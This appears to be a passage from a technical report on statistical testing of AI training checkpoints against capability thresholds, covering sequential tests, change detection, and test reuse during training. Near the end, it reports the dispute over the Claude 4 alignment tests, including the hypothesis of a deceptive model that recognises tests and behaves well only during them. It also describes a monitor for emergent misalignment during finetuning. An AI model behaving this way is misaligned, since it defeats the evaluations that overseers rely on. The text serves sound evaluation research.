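Researchers have mainly used these methods to compare models, and rarely to test a single model against a fixed threshold. The clearest evidence about repeated looks comes from Khosravi and Huo, who simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Two versions of the usual method, designed for a single look at a 5% error rate, made at least one false claim in 30% and 51% of simulations. With one planned look, both error rates were below 4%, so the repeated looks caused the increase. The method based on e-processes made a false claim in 1.6% of simulations.

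They also replayed the recorded answers of 395 models on six benchmarks. Halfway through MMLU, a large set of exam questions, their method had established 50% of the true differences among the 20 best models. On the smaller ARC-Challenge, it had established none by the halfway point and 82% by the end. The method can stop testing a model once it has determined whether that model belongs in the top three. Doing this for all 395 models took 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation, because most models were far from the top.

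The 6.2% figure is a poor guide to savings near a capability threshold. When Khosravi and Huo included only the 20 best models, which were closer together, settling the top three took 31%. Their method also requires a fixed set of models from the start, whereas checkpoints appear one after another during training. Their real-data guarantee covers performance on the benchmark itself. The questions come in random order, and the bettor's odds account for those that remain. For example, if a checkpoint has solved 30 of the first 50 tasks and the null hypothesis allows at most 50 of 100, then under the null it can solve at most 20 of the remaining 50, so the fair odds for the next task are based on 40%. The method therefore gains power towards the end of a benchmark, but this gain disappears if the claim concerns a larger population of tasks.

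Gao and colleagues studied repeated runs of one fixed benchmark, which is closer to what a developer does when rerunning a test. In 9 of 20 runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ranking of ten models differed from their ranking over all 20 runs. Their method settled 41 of the 45 pairwise comparisons after two complete runs, while the next-fastest method with the same guarantee took six.

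In 500 simulations with ten models and 100 questions, their method kept the family-wise error rate within 5%. An earlier method that treats questions as a stream of independent draws exceeded 5% both when models had different strengths on different questions and when related questions produced correlated results. Close comparisons still needed a lot of data. When the models' strengths varied between questions, the new method needed 56 complete runs to find 90% of the true differences, the smallest of which were about 4.5 percentage points. The guarantee applies only to the benchmark, so it doesn't account for chance in which tasks were sampled either.

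Other studies test rules for choosing the most informative questions. The CELEUS experiments reached the intended precision with 54% to 62% fewer questions than the comparison methods. Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules. If a rule rarely selects some questions, each of those must get a large weight when it is selected, and the bettor must keep every stake small to avoid losing everything on one surprising result.

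Zhou and colleagues faced the same problem when deciding whether an update had made a model better, worse or about the same. An AI judge grades every answer, and people check a sample. The usual sampling method skips answers the judge is confident about, and it needed more human checks as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues instead are more likely to check an answer if the judge could be badly wrong about it. Their method needed fewer human checks than the alternatives in simulations and on two sets of real questions. To keep the chance of any wrong decision to at most 5%, the method requires an e-value of at least 40 from each test, because either of two tests could lead to a wrong decision.

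Singh and Ray Chowdhury tested their stopping rule on five language models and report that false conclusions stayed below the permitted rate. With one small model on a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 8.2 percentage points higher than when the model generated a fixed number of answers and kept the best-rated one, and the rule used 61.7% less of the generation budget. Wald's test also performed well, but its guarantee didn't apply because the test always examined whichever answer was leading and estimated the rates from the same data. A developer that always tests its highest-scoring checkpoint would have the same problem, and giving each checkpoint its own e-process would solve it.

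### Is the loss of power worth it?

The main objection is that a test valid at every moment is less likely to detect a real effect at any single moment. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), a study of methods for evaluating public programs, found this loss when comparing such tests with one designed for a single date. In the running example, a 60% checkpoint reaches the fixed trigger of 60 tasks 54% of the time, while the bettor who stakes 20% reaches a wealth of 20 at some point during the 100 tasks about 40% of the time. The difference is larger after correction for 20 checkpoints: the checkpoint solves the 65 tasks required by the fixed test 18% of the time, and the 70 tasks required by the e-value 2.5% of the time.

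The e-process loses less power in longer tests. With up to 496 tasks, it reaches 400 in about 88% of tests of a 60% checkpoint, while the corrected fixed test detects the checkpoint in 95%. But the e-process uses about 280 tasks on average because it can stop early. Khosravi and Huo similarly found that fixed-sample methods established more differences at an early planned look, but that their own method matched or beat the strongest fixed-sample method on five of six benchmarks at a single planned look halfway through a benchmark.

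*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves that any valid fixed-size test can be turned into an anytime-valid one that gives the same result at the end. After each task, the developer calculates the chance that the checkpoint will still reach the trigger of 60 out of 100 tasks if its true rate is 50%. Dividing this by the 2.8% chance at the start gives an e-process. If the checkpoint has solved 50 of the first 80 tasks, it needs at least 10 of the last 20, which has a 59% chance at a true rate of 50%. The e-value is 0.59/0.028, or about 21, so the developer can already declare a crossing at the 5% level.

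This construction loses no power at 100 tasks, but a failed test cannot be extended. The bettor ends with about 35 if the checkpoint solved 60 tasks, and nothing if it solved 59. Under the steady 20% stake, the bettor would still have 5 if the checkpoint solved 59, and could reach 20 by betting on new tasks. A developer that is certain to stop at 100 tasks should therefore use the fixed test or its anytime-valid version. The steady stake is better for a developer that may want to extend the test.

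Another objection is that the e-value depends on the bettor's strategy. For a checkpoint that solves 60 of 100 tasks, stakes of 10%, 20% and 40% give e-values of 4.5, 7.5 and 0.8. Each is valid if the developer chose its stake beforehand, but choosing the highest afterwards is another form of multiple testing. The developer can avoid this by preregistering the strategy or dividing the money between several stakes. Fixed-size tests also depend on choices such as the trigger score, though usually less visibly.

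Related tasks are a more serious problem because they can make the e-value invalid. Suppose tasks come in groups of five, and a checkpoint with a 50% success rate always solves all or none of a group. Betting on each task separately multiplies the money by 1.2^5 = 2.49 or 0.8^5 = 0.33, an average of 1.41 per group instead of 1. Gao and colleagues therefore combine related questions into blocks and bet on each block as a whole. The developer has to define the blocks before testing, and larger blocks slow the test. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, their method identified the best four models after four runs, but a version that treated the entire benchmark as one block hadn't done so after 20. They also warn that runs with different random seeds may not be independent, for example if they share a cache.

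If a developer can't calculate fair odds, it can set the required value from past data. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that monitors an AI agent and raises an alarm when the agent seems likely to fail. The method takes the highest value the evidence reached in each of many successful past runs, and sets the alarm level so that few of those runs would have reached it. Keeping the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, including 1% for the chance of an unlucky sample, requires at least 113 successful runs. A developer is unlikely to have 113 independent checkpoints that it knows to be just below the threshold, so for capability tests it would have to rely on simulated ones.

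## How can tests allow for a model that improves between checkpoints?

A Bonferroni correction treats 20 checkpoints as 20 unrelated claims, so the score of checkpoint 14 has no bearing on the test of checkpoint 15. This wastes information, because checkpoint 15 is checkpoint 14 after a little more training. But that training also changes the model, so the scores aren't 20 measurements of one quantity.

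A model's ability usually rises during training. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a report on training a small Hindi language model, found that scores on most of its ten benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the number of training steps. The developers then dropped benchmarks that were noisy or didn't track training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers also removed some noisy benchmarks. Published training curves may therefore look smoother than the actual changes in ability.

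Ability can also jump or fall. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested public checkpoints of the Pythia language models on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In all five series of checkpoints, induction was almost absent at one checkpoint and strong at the next. One of the smallest models later lost much of this ability.

Pooling all the scores can hide a late crossing. Suppose again that the first 14 checkpoints have a true success rate of 50% and the last six have 60%. Together they solve about 1,060 of 2,000 tasks, or 53%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The 95% interval, about 51% to 55%, excludes the latest checkpoint's true rate of 60%. Wald's running total has the same problem if the developer carries it over from one checkpoint to the next without a lower boundary. It falls by about 2 at each 50% checkpoint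 and reaches −29 after 14 of them. The model would then need 16 checkpoints at 60% to raise the total to the crossing boundary of 2.94.

### Fitting a trend

A trend fit uses the earlier scores to estimate where the model is now. If ability rises in a straight line, the developer can fit a line to all the scores and read off its value at the latest checkpoint. For n equally spaced checkpoints with independent errors, the standard error of that value is

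standard error of one score × √(2(2n − 1)/(n(n + 1)))

With 20 checkpoints, the standard error is 5 × 0.43, or about 2.2 points. A single test would need more than 500 tasks to be as precise. The gain is smaller if every checkpoint attempts the same tasks, because fitting a line doesn't average out the error from which tasks were drawn. In the earlier example, with 3 points of data noise and 4 points of prediction noise, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

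The method fails when the true rate jumps suddenly. If the rate is 50% up to checkpoint 14 and 60% at checkpoint 15, the line through the first 15 scores ends at about 52% on average, with a 95% interval of 5 points on either side. A developer that clears a checkpoint when the whole interval is below 60% would wrongly clear checkpoint 15 about 87% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. Fitting the line to only the last five scores lowers this to about 18%, but raises the standard error to 3.9 points, which is not much better than that of a single test.

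Averaging neighboring checkpoints has the same weakness. An average of the last four scores would put checkpoint 15 at 52.5%. Heineman and colleagues found, though, that averaging reduces noise and makes small models better predictors of how large models will perform.

A *monotone* fit makes the weaker assumption that ability never falls. The latest checkpoint is then at least as capable as the average of any run of checkpoints leading up to it, so the developer can use that average to set a lower limit on the latest checkpoint's ability. Suppose the last six of 20 checkpoints each solve 60 of 100 tasks and the earlier ones each solve 50. With a Bonferroni correction for choosing among 20 possible starting points for the run, the 95% interval for checkpoint 20 is 54% to 70%, compared with 50% to 70% from its own 100 tasks alone.

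A monotone fit doesn't tighten the upper limit on the latest checkpoint's ability, because low scores from earlier checkpoints don't limit how far ability has since jumped. The fit can therefore help to show that a checkpoint has crossed the threshold, but not that it is still below it. If post-training has reduced the ability, the lower limit may also be too high.

### Shrinking extreme scores

A *hierarchical model* treats the true rates of the checkpoints as related quantities that vary around a common average or trend. It estimates how much they vary and then moves each score towards the trend, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. If the true rates and the test errors both follow normal curves, the estimate for one checkpoint is

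estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × trend value

w = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the true rates around the trend, and the noise is the standard error of a score. If both are 5 points, w is one half, so a score of 64 where the trend is 50 gives an estimate of 57. For pass/fail tests, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version that models the number of correct answers directly.

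Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that such a model can replace a correction. A classical correction widens the intervals without changing the estimates. Shrinkage moves the extreme estimates, which are the most likely to be partly due to luck, and it moves them furthest when the true differences appear small. In the running example, the highest of 20 scores averages about 59% when every checkpoint's true score is 50%. With a spread of 2.2 points, w is about one sixth, and that checkpoint's estimate drops below 52%.

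Gelman and colleagues give the example of eight experiments on coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test, each in a different school. The largest raw effect was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the hierarchical model reduced it to 11. They then simulated 1,000 sets of eight schools with small true differences and compared every pair. The uncorrected classical method found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and the hierarchical model did so in 5%. The differences found by the classical method were in the right direction only 63% of the time, compared with 89% for the hierarchical model. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that researchers using the hierarchical model can claim confidence in fewer comparisons.

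They also dismiss the usual worry about false positives, because two schools almost never have exactly equal effects. That reason doesn't apply to a capability threshold, because the null hypothesis that a checkpoint is below 60% covers a range of abilities and may well be true.

Gelman and colleagues concede that their approach puts "more of a burden on the model", and this burden is heavy for capability tests. Suppose 19 checkpoints have a true rate of 50% and the latest has jumped to 60%. The spread of the true rates is then 2.2 points, so a hierarchical model with a flat trend gives the latest score a weight of one sixth. If the latest checkpoint solves 60 of 100 tasks, the estimate is about 52%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 56%. With the spread fixed at that value, the interval would reach 60% only if the checkpoint solved at least 84 tasks. The model attributes most of a real jump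 to chance because the earlier checkpoints had no similar jump. A distribution that allows for occasional large departures would shrink the score less, but the developer would have to decide how common jumps are before seeing one.

Pooling can settle undecided cases. When Pilditch tested each of his nine settings separately, six supported the conclusion that early stopping had a negligible effect on the score, and three were undecided. After partial pooling, all nine supported it. This is reasonable if the settings are alike. A developer that pooled checkpoints in the same way could clear a checkpoint whose own results were inconclusive.

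### Accumulating evidence since a possible change

Change detection doesn't assume a smooth trend. It asks whether ability has risen at some unknown point and uses only the evidence since then. The classic procedure is the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its recursion as

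W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ_n), starting from W_0 = 0

Here ℓ_n is the log-likelihood ratio for the nth result, as in Wald's test. The total can't fall below zero, so weak early checkpoints don't build up a deficit that later ones must overcome.

In the running example, the log-likelihood ratio for a checkpoint is almost exactly 0.405 × (tasks solved − 55). Dividing by 0.405 gives a rule that needs no logarithms. After each checkpoint, the developer adds the number of tasks solved to a running total, subtracts 55, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. Suppose the developer raises an alarm when the total reaches 12.

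| Checkpoint | Tasks solved | Solved minus 55 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 53 | −2 | 0 |
| 13 | 57 | +2 | 2 |
| 14 | 49 | −6 | 0 |
| 15 | 59 | +4 | 4 |
| 16 | 62 | +7 | 11 |
| 17 | 58 | +3 | 14 (alarm) |

No single score comes near the Bonferroni trigger of 65, but three fairly high scores in a row are enough to raise an alarm. If the errors are independent and every checkpoint is at 50%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 4% of series of 20 checkpoints, roughly the same as the Bonferroni trigger. It is much better at detecting a lasting rise to 60% at checkpoint 15. It misses the rise at all six remaining checkpoints in about 3% of series, compared with 31% for the Bonferroni trigger, and the average time to detection falls from 5.6 checkpoints to 3.0.

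For large jumps, a rule that judges each result on its own can work better than a running total. Such a rule is known as a Shewhart chart, and Xie and colleagues report that it has the best chance of detecting a change the moment it occurs. If the model jumped from 50% to 70%, the trigger of 65 would catch it immediately 88% of the time, compared with about 80% for the running total. A developer could use both rules and divide the permitted error between them.

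A checkpoint may have reached the capability threshold even if the CUSUM hasn't raised an alarm. When the model rises to 60%, the total reaches 12 at that checkpoint only 12% of the time. A developer that wants to release checkpoint 15 therefore still needs to test it against the cautious null hypothesis.

### E-detectors

The 4% figure assumes that every harmless checkpoint has a true rate of exactly 50%, although a real model might rise from 30% to 45% without crossing anything. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a method that allows for such changes. In betting terms, a new bettor with 1 unit of money joins before every checkpoint, and all the bettors bet that the model will solve its tasks. The detector M is their combined money:

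M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1), starting from M_0 = 0

L_n is the e-value of checkpoint n, calculated here with the earlier 20% stake. That bet is valid for any true rate up to 50%, so the model's ability can change between checkpoints without affecting the guarantee, as long as the true rate stays within that limit.

If every checkpoint up to number 14 solves exactly 50 tasks, the detector's value stays at about 0.15. If the next three each solve 60, the value rises to 8.6, then 72, then 546. The developer stops at checkpoint 17 if the alarm level is 400, because the value has then passed it.

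The guarantee follows from the money the bettors bring in. After n checkpoints they have contributed n units, and while the null hypothesis is true they can't expect a profit. At the time of a false alarm they hold at least 400, so

400 ≤ expected money at the alarm ≤ expected number of checkpoints before the alarm

The average time before a false alarm is therefore at least 400 checkpoints. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) also gives a bound for a fixed period, under which the chance of a false alarm in the first m checkpoints is at most m/400, or 5% for 20 checkpoints.

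A version of CUSUM replaces M_{n−1} + 1 with the larger of M_{n−1} and 1, and has the same guarantee. Shin and colleagues recommend the version that adds up all the bettors' money, because at the same alarm level it never detects a change later than the CUSUM version does.

Both versions, like any product of e-values, need new tasks for each checkpoint. If the developer reuses a set of 100 tasks that happens to contain 55 easy ones, a checkpoint with a true success rate of 50% scores 53 on average. The CUSUM rule in the table then raises a false alarm after roughly 100 checkpoints on average, instead of about 490.

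### Why not limit the chance of any false alarm?

Statisticians usually judge a change-detection method by its average time to a false alarm when nothing changes (the *average run length*) and its average delay in detecting a real change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of this trade-off, in 1971. He measured delay in the worst case and showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare. Later work proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal.

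For long run lengths, the shortest possible delay is roughly the logarithm of the average run length divided by the average evidence per result. In the running example, a 60% checkpoint adds about 2.01 to the log-likelihood ratio, so an average run length of 490 gives

ln(490)/2.01 ≈ 3.1 checkpoints

Doubling the average run length adds only about a third of a checkpoint to the delay.

The family-wise error rate would be a stricter target, but no procedure can run forever, keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, and still detect every change within a bounded average delay. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 50% can solve 60 tasks by luck, and this can happen at several checkpoints in a row. In an endless series, any such run of luck eventually occurs, so a rule that always responds to one will eventually give a false alarm. A rule that limits the total chance of a false alarm must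 therefore require more and more evidence as time goes on.

Shin and colleagues describe a test that adds a new bettor at each checkpoint. Each bettor starts with less money than the last, so that the starting amounts never total more than 1, and an alarm level of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Suppose the bettor at checkpoint n starts with 1/(n(n + 1)). If the model scores a steady 60% from checkpoint 15, the bettor that starts there takes about five checkpoints to reach 20. If the rise comes at checkpoint 1,000, the bettor that starts there takes about nine. The delay grows without limit, with the logarithm of the time before the change. It grows faster under the scheme in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), roughly with the square root of that time.

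Because training runs end, a developer can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole series of checkpoints. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives alarm levels that do this when the length of the series is known. For an unknown length, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, propose a CUSUM with an alarm level that rises with the logarithm of time. They limit both the chance of a false alarm and the chance that detection takes longer than a chosen delay. The second limit is more useful for capability crossings than a limit on the average delay, because an average can hide a few very long delays.

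### Studies of AI training

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, presented an early theoretical model of late detection. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of a model's ability. A function r describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If r is constant, the estimate falls short of the true level by 1/r on average, and the chance that a crossing remains undetected is

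e^(−r × distance past the threshold)

A model exactly at the threshold therefore always goes undetected, and it has to move about 3/r beyond the threshold before the chance of detection reaches 95%. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current level of ability with tests for more severe dangers. They assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, so false crossings can't occur in their analysis. Their analysis also uses no measured detection rates, and they acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate.

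*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms on real checkpoints, but for a harmful tendency rather than a capability. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. The alarm measures how far the model's internal activity has moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. It then predicts the share of misaligned answers and flags the checkpoint if the prediction is above 6%.

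The study used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs on held-out datasets. The alarm missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. If the false flags were independent, a harmless run of 13 checkpoints would have a 23% chance of at least one false flag. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm went off at or before the crossing in 20 and after it in the other four. Nghiem and colleagues propose using the alarm, which takes little compute, to decide when to run a full behavioral test. They warn that it may need recalibration if the architecture or training method changes.

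Howe tried to forecast a jump in training, the appearance of induction. He trained 30 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that differed only in their random seed. Induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. An internal component that attends to the previous token appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training up to induction. Howe used 15 of the runs to set forecast intervals 300 steps wide, and these were correct for all 15 of the others. In two further tests, with every rule fixed in advance, 10 out of 10 and 9 out of 10 intervals were correct.

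The gradual improvement in behavior just before the jump was almost unrelated to the jump's timing (correlation −0.03), so a trend fitted to those scores would have been little help in predicting when it would come. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

Howe also trained models that couldn't develop induction, to count false alarms. In the original artificial language, the internal signal gave none. He then built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was blocked. Also requiring a behavioral sign at the same checkpoint removed these errors. Howe describes the combined rule as certified because it gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a false-alarm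 rate of up to about 9%.

Howe's fixed lead of 975 steps also failed when he changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, made the gap 2.27 times as long. He replaced the fixed lead with a proportional rule, which was correct in all five runs of a new test. The study covers one simple ability with a known internal precursor. Developers don't know of such precursors for most dangerous capabilities, and they can't usually train dozens of copies of a frontier model to calibrate an alarm.

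## What if training reacts to the test scores?

The methods so far assume that test scores don't affect later training. In practice, the people who train a model often see its scores and act on them, so the test tasks help shape the later checkpoints they are used to evaluate. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls analysis *adaptive* when each step depends on earlier results from the same data.

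The error rates in the earlier sections are unreliable if training reacts to the test scores. For example, the 4.2% chance of wrongly clearing a 60% checkpoint at a cutoff of 51 assumes that the 100 tasks are a random sample. If earlier scores on the same tasks influenced the checkpoint's training, the tasks are no longer a random sample, and the chance of wrongly clearing the checkpoint can be much higher, depending on how the developer used the scores.

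### Choosing a checkpoint, changing it, or training on the test

In the mildest case, the developer uses the scores only to choose among finished checkpoints. Suppose all 20 have a true rate of 60% and the developer releases the one with the lowest score. That score averages about 51 if the errors are independent, but the same checkpoint averages 60 on new tasks. The usual corrections, such as the Bonferroni cutoff of 45, still work because all 20 checkpoints existed before anyone saw a score.

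In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this effect on real language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They took 75 fine-tuning runs, most with 10 or 11 saved checkpoints, and randomly split the test questions in half. The checkpoint that did best on one half beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

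Changing the training in response to a score is more serious. Suppose a checkpoint has a true success rate of 60% and always gives the same result on a given task. The developer makes 20 small changes to its training. Each change randomly redraws the results on a different group of five test tasks without altering the true success rate. The developer keeps a change if the score falls and undoes it otherwise. Each group ends up with the lower of two chance results, which averages 2.4 solved tasks instead of 3, so the final score averages 48 instead of 60.

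| How the developer arrives at a checkpoint | True rate | Average score on the tasks it used | Average score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names it in advance | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Picks the lowest of 20 | 60% | 51 | 60 |
| Picks the highest of 20 | 50% | 59 | 50 |
| Keeps each of 20 changes only if the score falls | 60% | 48 | 60 |

In the last row, the developer would wrongly clear the checkpoint about 80% of the time with a cutoff of 51, and still 28% of the time with the Bonferroni cutoff of 45. The correction fails because it accounts for only the 21 versions the developer tested. Keeping or undoing each of 20 changes could have led to 2^20 different models, about a million, and the scores determined which one the developer built. The example is deliberately extreme, since a real change that lowers the score on the test tasks will often lower true ability too.

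Developers use test results this way for some purposes. The Claude 4 system card describes how Anthropic tested its safeguards throughout fine-tuning and promptly passed the findings to the fine-tuning team, which improved later versions. Claude Opus 4 then gave harmless responses to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests, with a margin of 0.30 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance, so if the final test included the requests that prompted the improvements, the margin would not cover the effect of fitting the model to them.

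In the worst case, the model trains on the test tasks themselves. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that the researchers overfitted to public tests. On questions about stories, it scored 99.5% in one setup, while the best model on the public leaderboard scored 80.4%. No statistical correction can fix this, because the score measures how well the model memorized the test.

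A developer can also inherit this problem from a base model, the raw model from which developers build an assistant. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some publicly available base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the models' ranking. On a test of dangerous capabilities, leaked answers would mainly cause false crossings. Training a model to refuse or fail the leaked tasks would instead cause missed crossings, because the model could still succeed at similar tasks that the developer never tested.

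### The dispute over the Claude 4 alignment tests

In May 2025, the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist raised this problem about the alignment assessment in the Claude 4 system card, which tests for tendencies such as deceiving people or pursuing hidden goals. As nostalgebraist read the card, Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints, used the results to guide training, and in effect continued until the model passed enough of them. Such a procedure ensures that the released model passes, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is safe.

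On this view, a badly behaved model could pass the tests for several reasons. It might recognize the tests and behave well only during them, or it might have learned to behave well only in the tested cases. It might also be the first checkpoint to pass by luck, while others much like it often fail similar tests. The critic strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was deceptive, but found little evidence in the card that it wasn't.

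Two of the report's authors replied. One said that the team had not iterated very hard against the assessment, and that the assessment didn't rely on a fixed set of tests. The testers adapted their methods, so passing would mean that their best current attempts no longer drew out bad behavior. This author conceded that the same worry applies to a changing set of methods, because a developer can iterate against that too. The author also agreed that the criticism described some routine training, such as teaching the model to refuse harmful requests.

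The other author explained that the team relied less on tests that had informed training. It had not held back any tests until the end, so training and testing were not completely separate, but this author thought they were separate enough. The author also thought it was useful to test early checkpoints, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point during training.

The two sides largely agreed on the statistics but disagreed about how much iteration had taken place. Outsiders can't tell from the card, which doesn't list the changes that followed each test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends logging every run and its purpose, which would help.

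The argument about luck applies equally to capability thresholds. If a developer keeps producing checkpoints with a true rate of 60% until one solves 51 or fewer tasks, it will need about 24 checkpoints on average, assuming independent errors. Anthropic gives decision-makers the scores from all checkpoints, which protects against this as long as they don't discount the high scores.

The argument about feedback applies less directly to dangerous abilities. Developers train models to behave well, but dangerous abilities mostly grow as a by-product of general training, so there is usually less pressure on those scores. The pressure increases if a model is near a threshold and the developer tries to bring it back below, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data. If the developer then retests with the same tasks, a lower score would show that the model had become worse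 at those tasks, but it may not have lost the ability. Changing the tests, as the Anthropic team did, gives fresher evidence, but the developer has to work out a trigger score for each new test.

### How much harm has reuse done?

Researchers in machine learning have reused a few public test sets for years, and many expected this to inflate the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by building new test sets for two popular image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. They divide the drop into three parts:

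drop in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap comes from fitting models to the old test set, and the distribution gap comes from a systematic difference in difficulty between the old and new images. With 10,000 images, sampling error was about 1 point either way, which was too small to explain the drop. Later models tended to lose less accuracy than earlier ones. Adaptivity should have made them lose the most, because researchers had spent longer tuning them on the old set. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet accuracy by keeping only the easiest images.

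Competitions gave a similar result. A study of about a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, where organizers had kept fresh test data, found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were "deeply surprised" by such findings.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* by training 36,000 small image and language models. In each run, they trained 30 versions with different settings and chose one by its test score and one by its score on separate validation data. Choosing by test score gave a significant but often small advantage. On CIFAR-10, 48% of runs showed no difference, nearly always because both methods picked the same version. In 20 of 24 combinations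 of model and benchmark, the average advantage was smaller than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

These results are less reassuring for a developer with a fixed threshold, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but may change a threshold decision. In the running example, a bias of one standard error, or 5 points, would raise the chance of wrongly clearing a 60% checkpoint from 4.2% to about 24%. The fall of 11 points or more on ImageNet would also matter to this developer, even though overfitting didn't cause it, because it shows that a careful attempt to write equivalent tasks can produce a test of quite different difficulty.

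Scores on smaller benchmarks can also be inflated more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that someone who deliberately exploits the feedback from k tests on n tasks can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For the same number of tests, this worst-case inflation is ten times as large with 100 tasks as with 10,000.

### Reserving tasks and drawing new ones

The simplest protection is a reserved set of tasks that the developer uses once, after making all training decisions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares this to keeping the test data in a vault until the end of the analysis. The chance of wrongly clearing a 60% checkpoint is then 4.2% again, no matter how many earlier scores influenced its training.

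After a failed test, the developer will presumably try to fix the problem, and the reserved tasks will then have guided training, a difficulty nostalgebraist also acknowledged. The developer could prepare two reserved sets and divide the permitted 5% chance of a false clearance between them, with a cutoff of 49 on each. The total chance would be at most 3.4%, but after a second failure the developer would need more tasks and a limit above 5%. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends a similar rotation for repeated benchmark contests, in which each old test set becomes a validation set after its round.

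A stronger fix is to draw new tasks for every checkpoint. The developer finishes each checkpoint before drawing its tasks, so those tasks can't have influenced it. The Bonferroni, fixed-sequence and e-value guarantees then all hold, however strongly training reacts to earlier scores. The developer must still correct for testing 20 checkpoints, and it needs 2,000 tasks instead of 100. New tasks of the same type don't help if training has fitted the model to that type of task rather than to the underlying ability.

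*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a different protocol, which suits a developer that wants to choose among finished candidates and estimate how well its choice will perform. The developer fixes a shortlist and then repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks. In each split, one part determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the other part supplies the scores. In the paper's experiments with prompts for language models, the winner's own score could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change which system looked best.

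Their result is an average over the candidates, though, and the default weights are nearly equal. Two candidates that score 50% and 60% get weights of about 47.5% and 52.5%. So a developer that will release only one of them still needs to test that one separately.

### Revealing less about the scores

If new tasks are too expensive, the developer can reuse old ones and limit what the training team learns from them. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate procedure answers only yes-or-no questions about the test data and stops after a set number of "yes" answers.

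Suppose an evaluation team keeps the tasks secret and tells the training team only whether each checkpoint is cleared. The training team may change anything after a refusal, but testing ends at the first clearance. Checkpoint 15 is therefore tested only if the first fourteen were refused, so the training team has received the same fourteen answers whatever the tasks were. This means the tasks can't have influenced checkpoint 15, and the Bonferroni cutoff of 45 still limits the chance of a false clearance to 3.4%, even though all 20 checkpoints are tested on the same tasks.

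Every additional answer weakens this protection. If testing continues until a second clearance, checkpoint 20 has 20 possible histories, because there was either no earlier clearance or one at any of the 19 previous checkpoints. Over the whole series, the correction has to cover 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 possible checkpoints instead of 20, and the cutoff falls to 42. If the team reports exact scores, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible histories before the third checkpoint.

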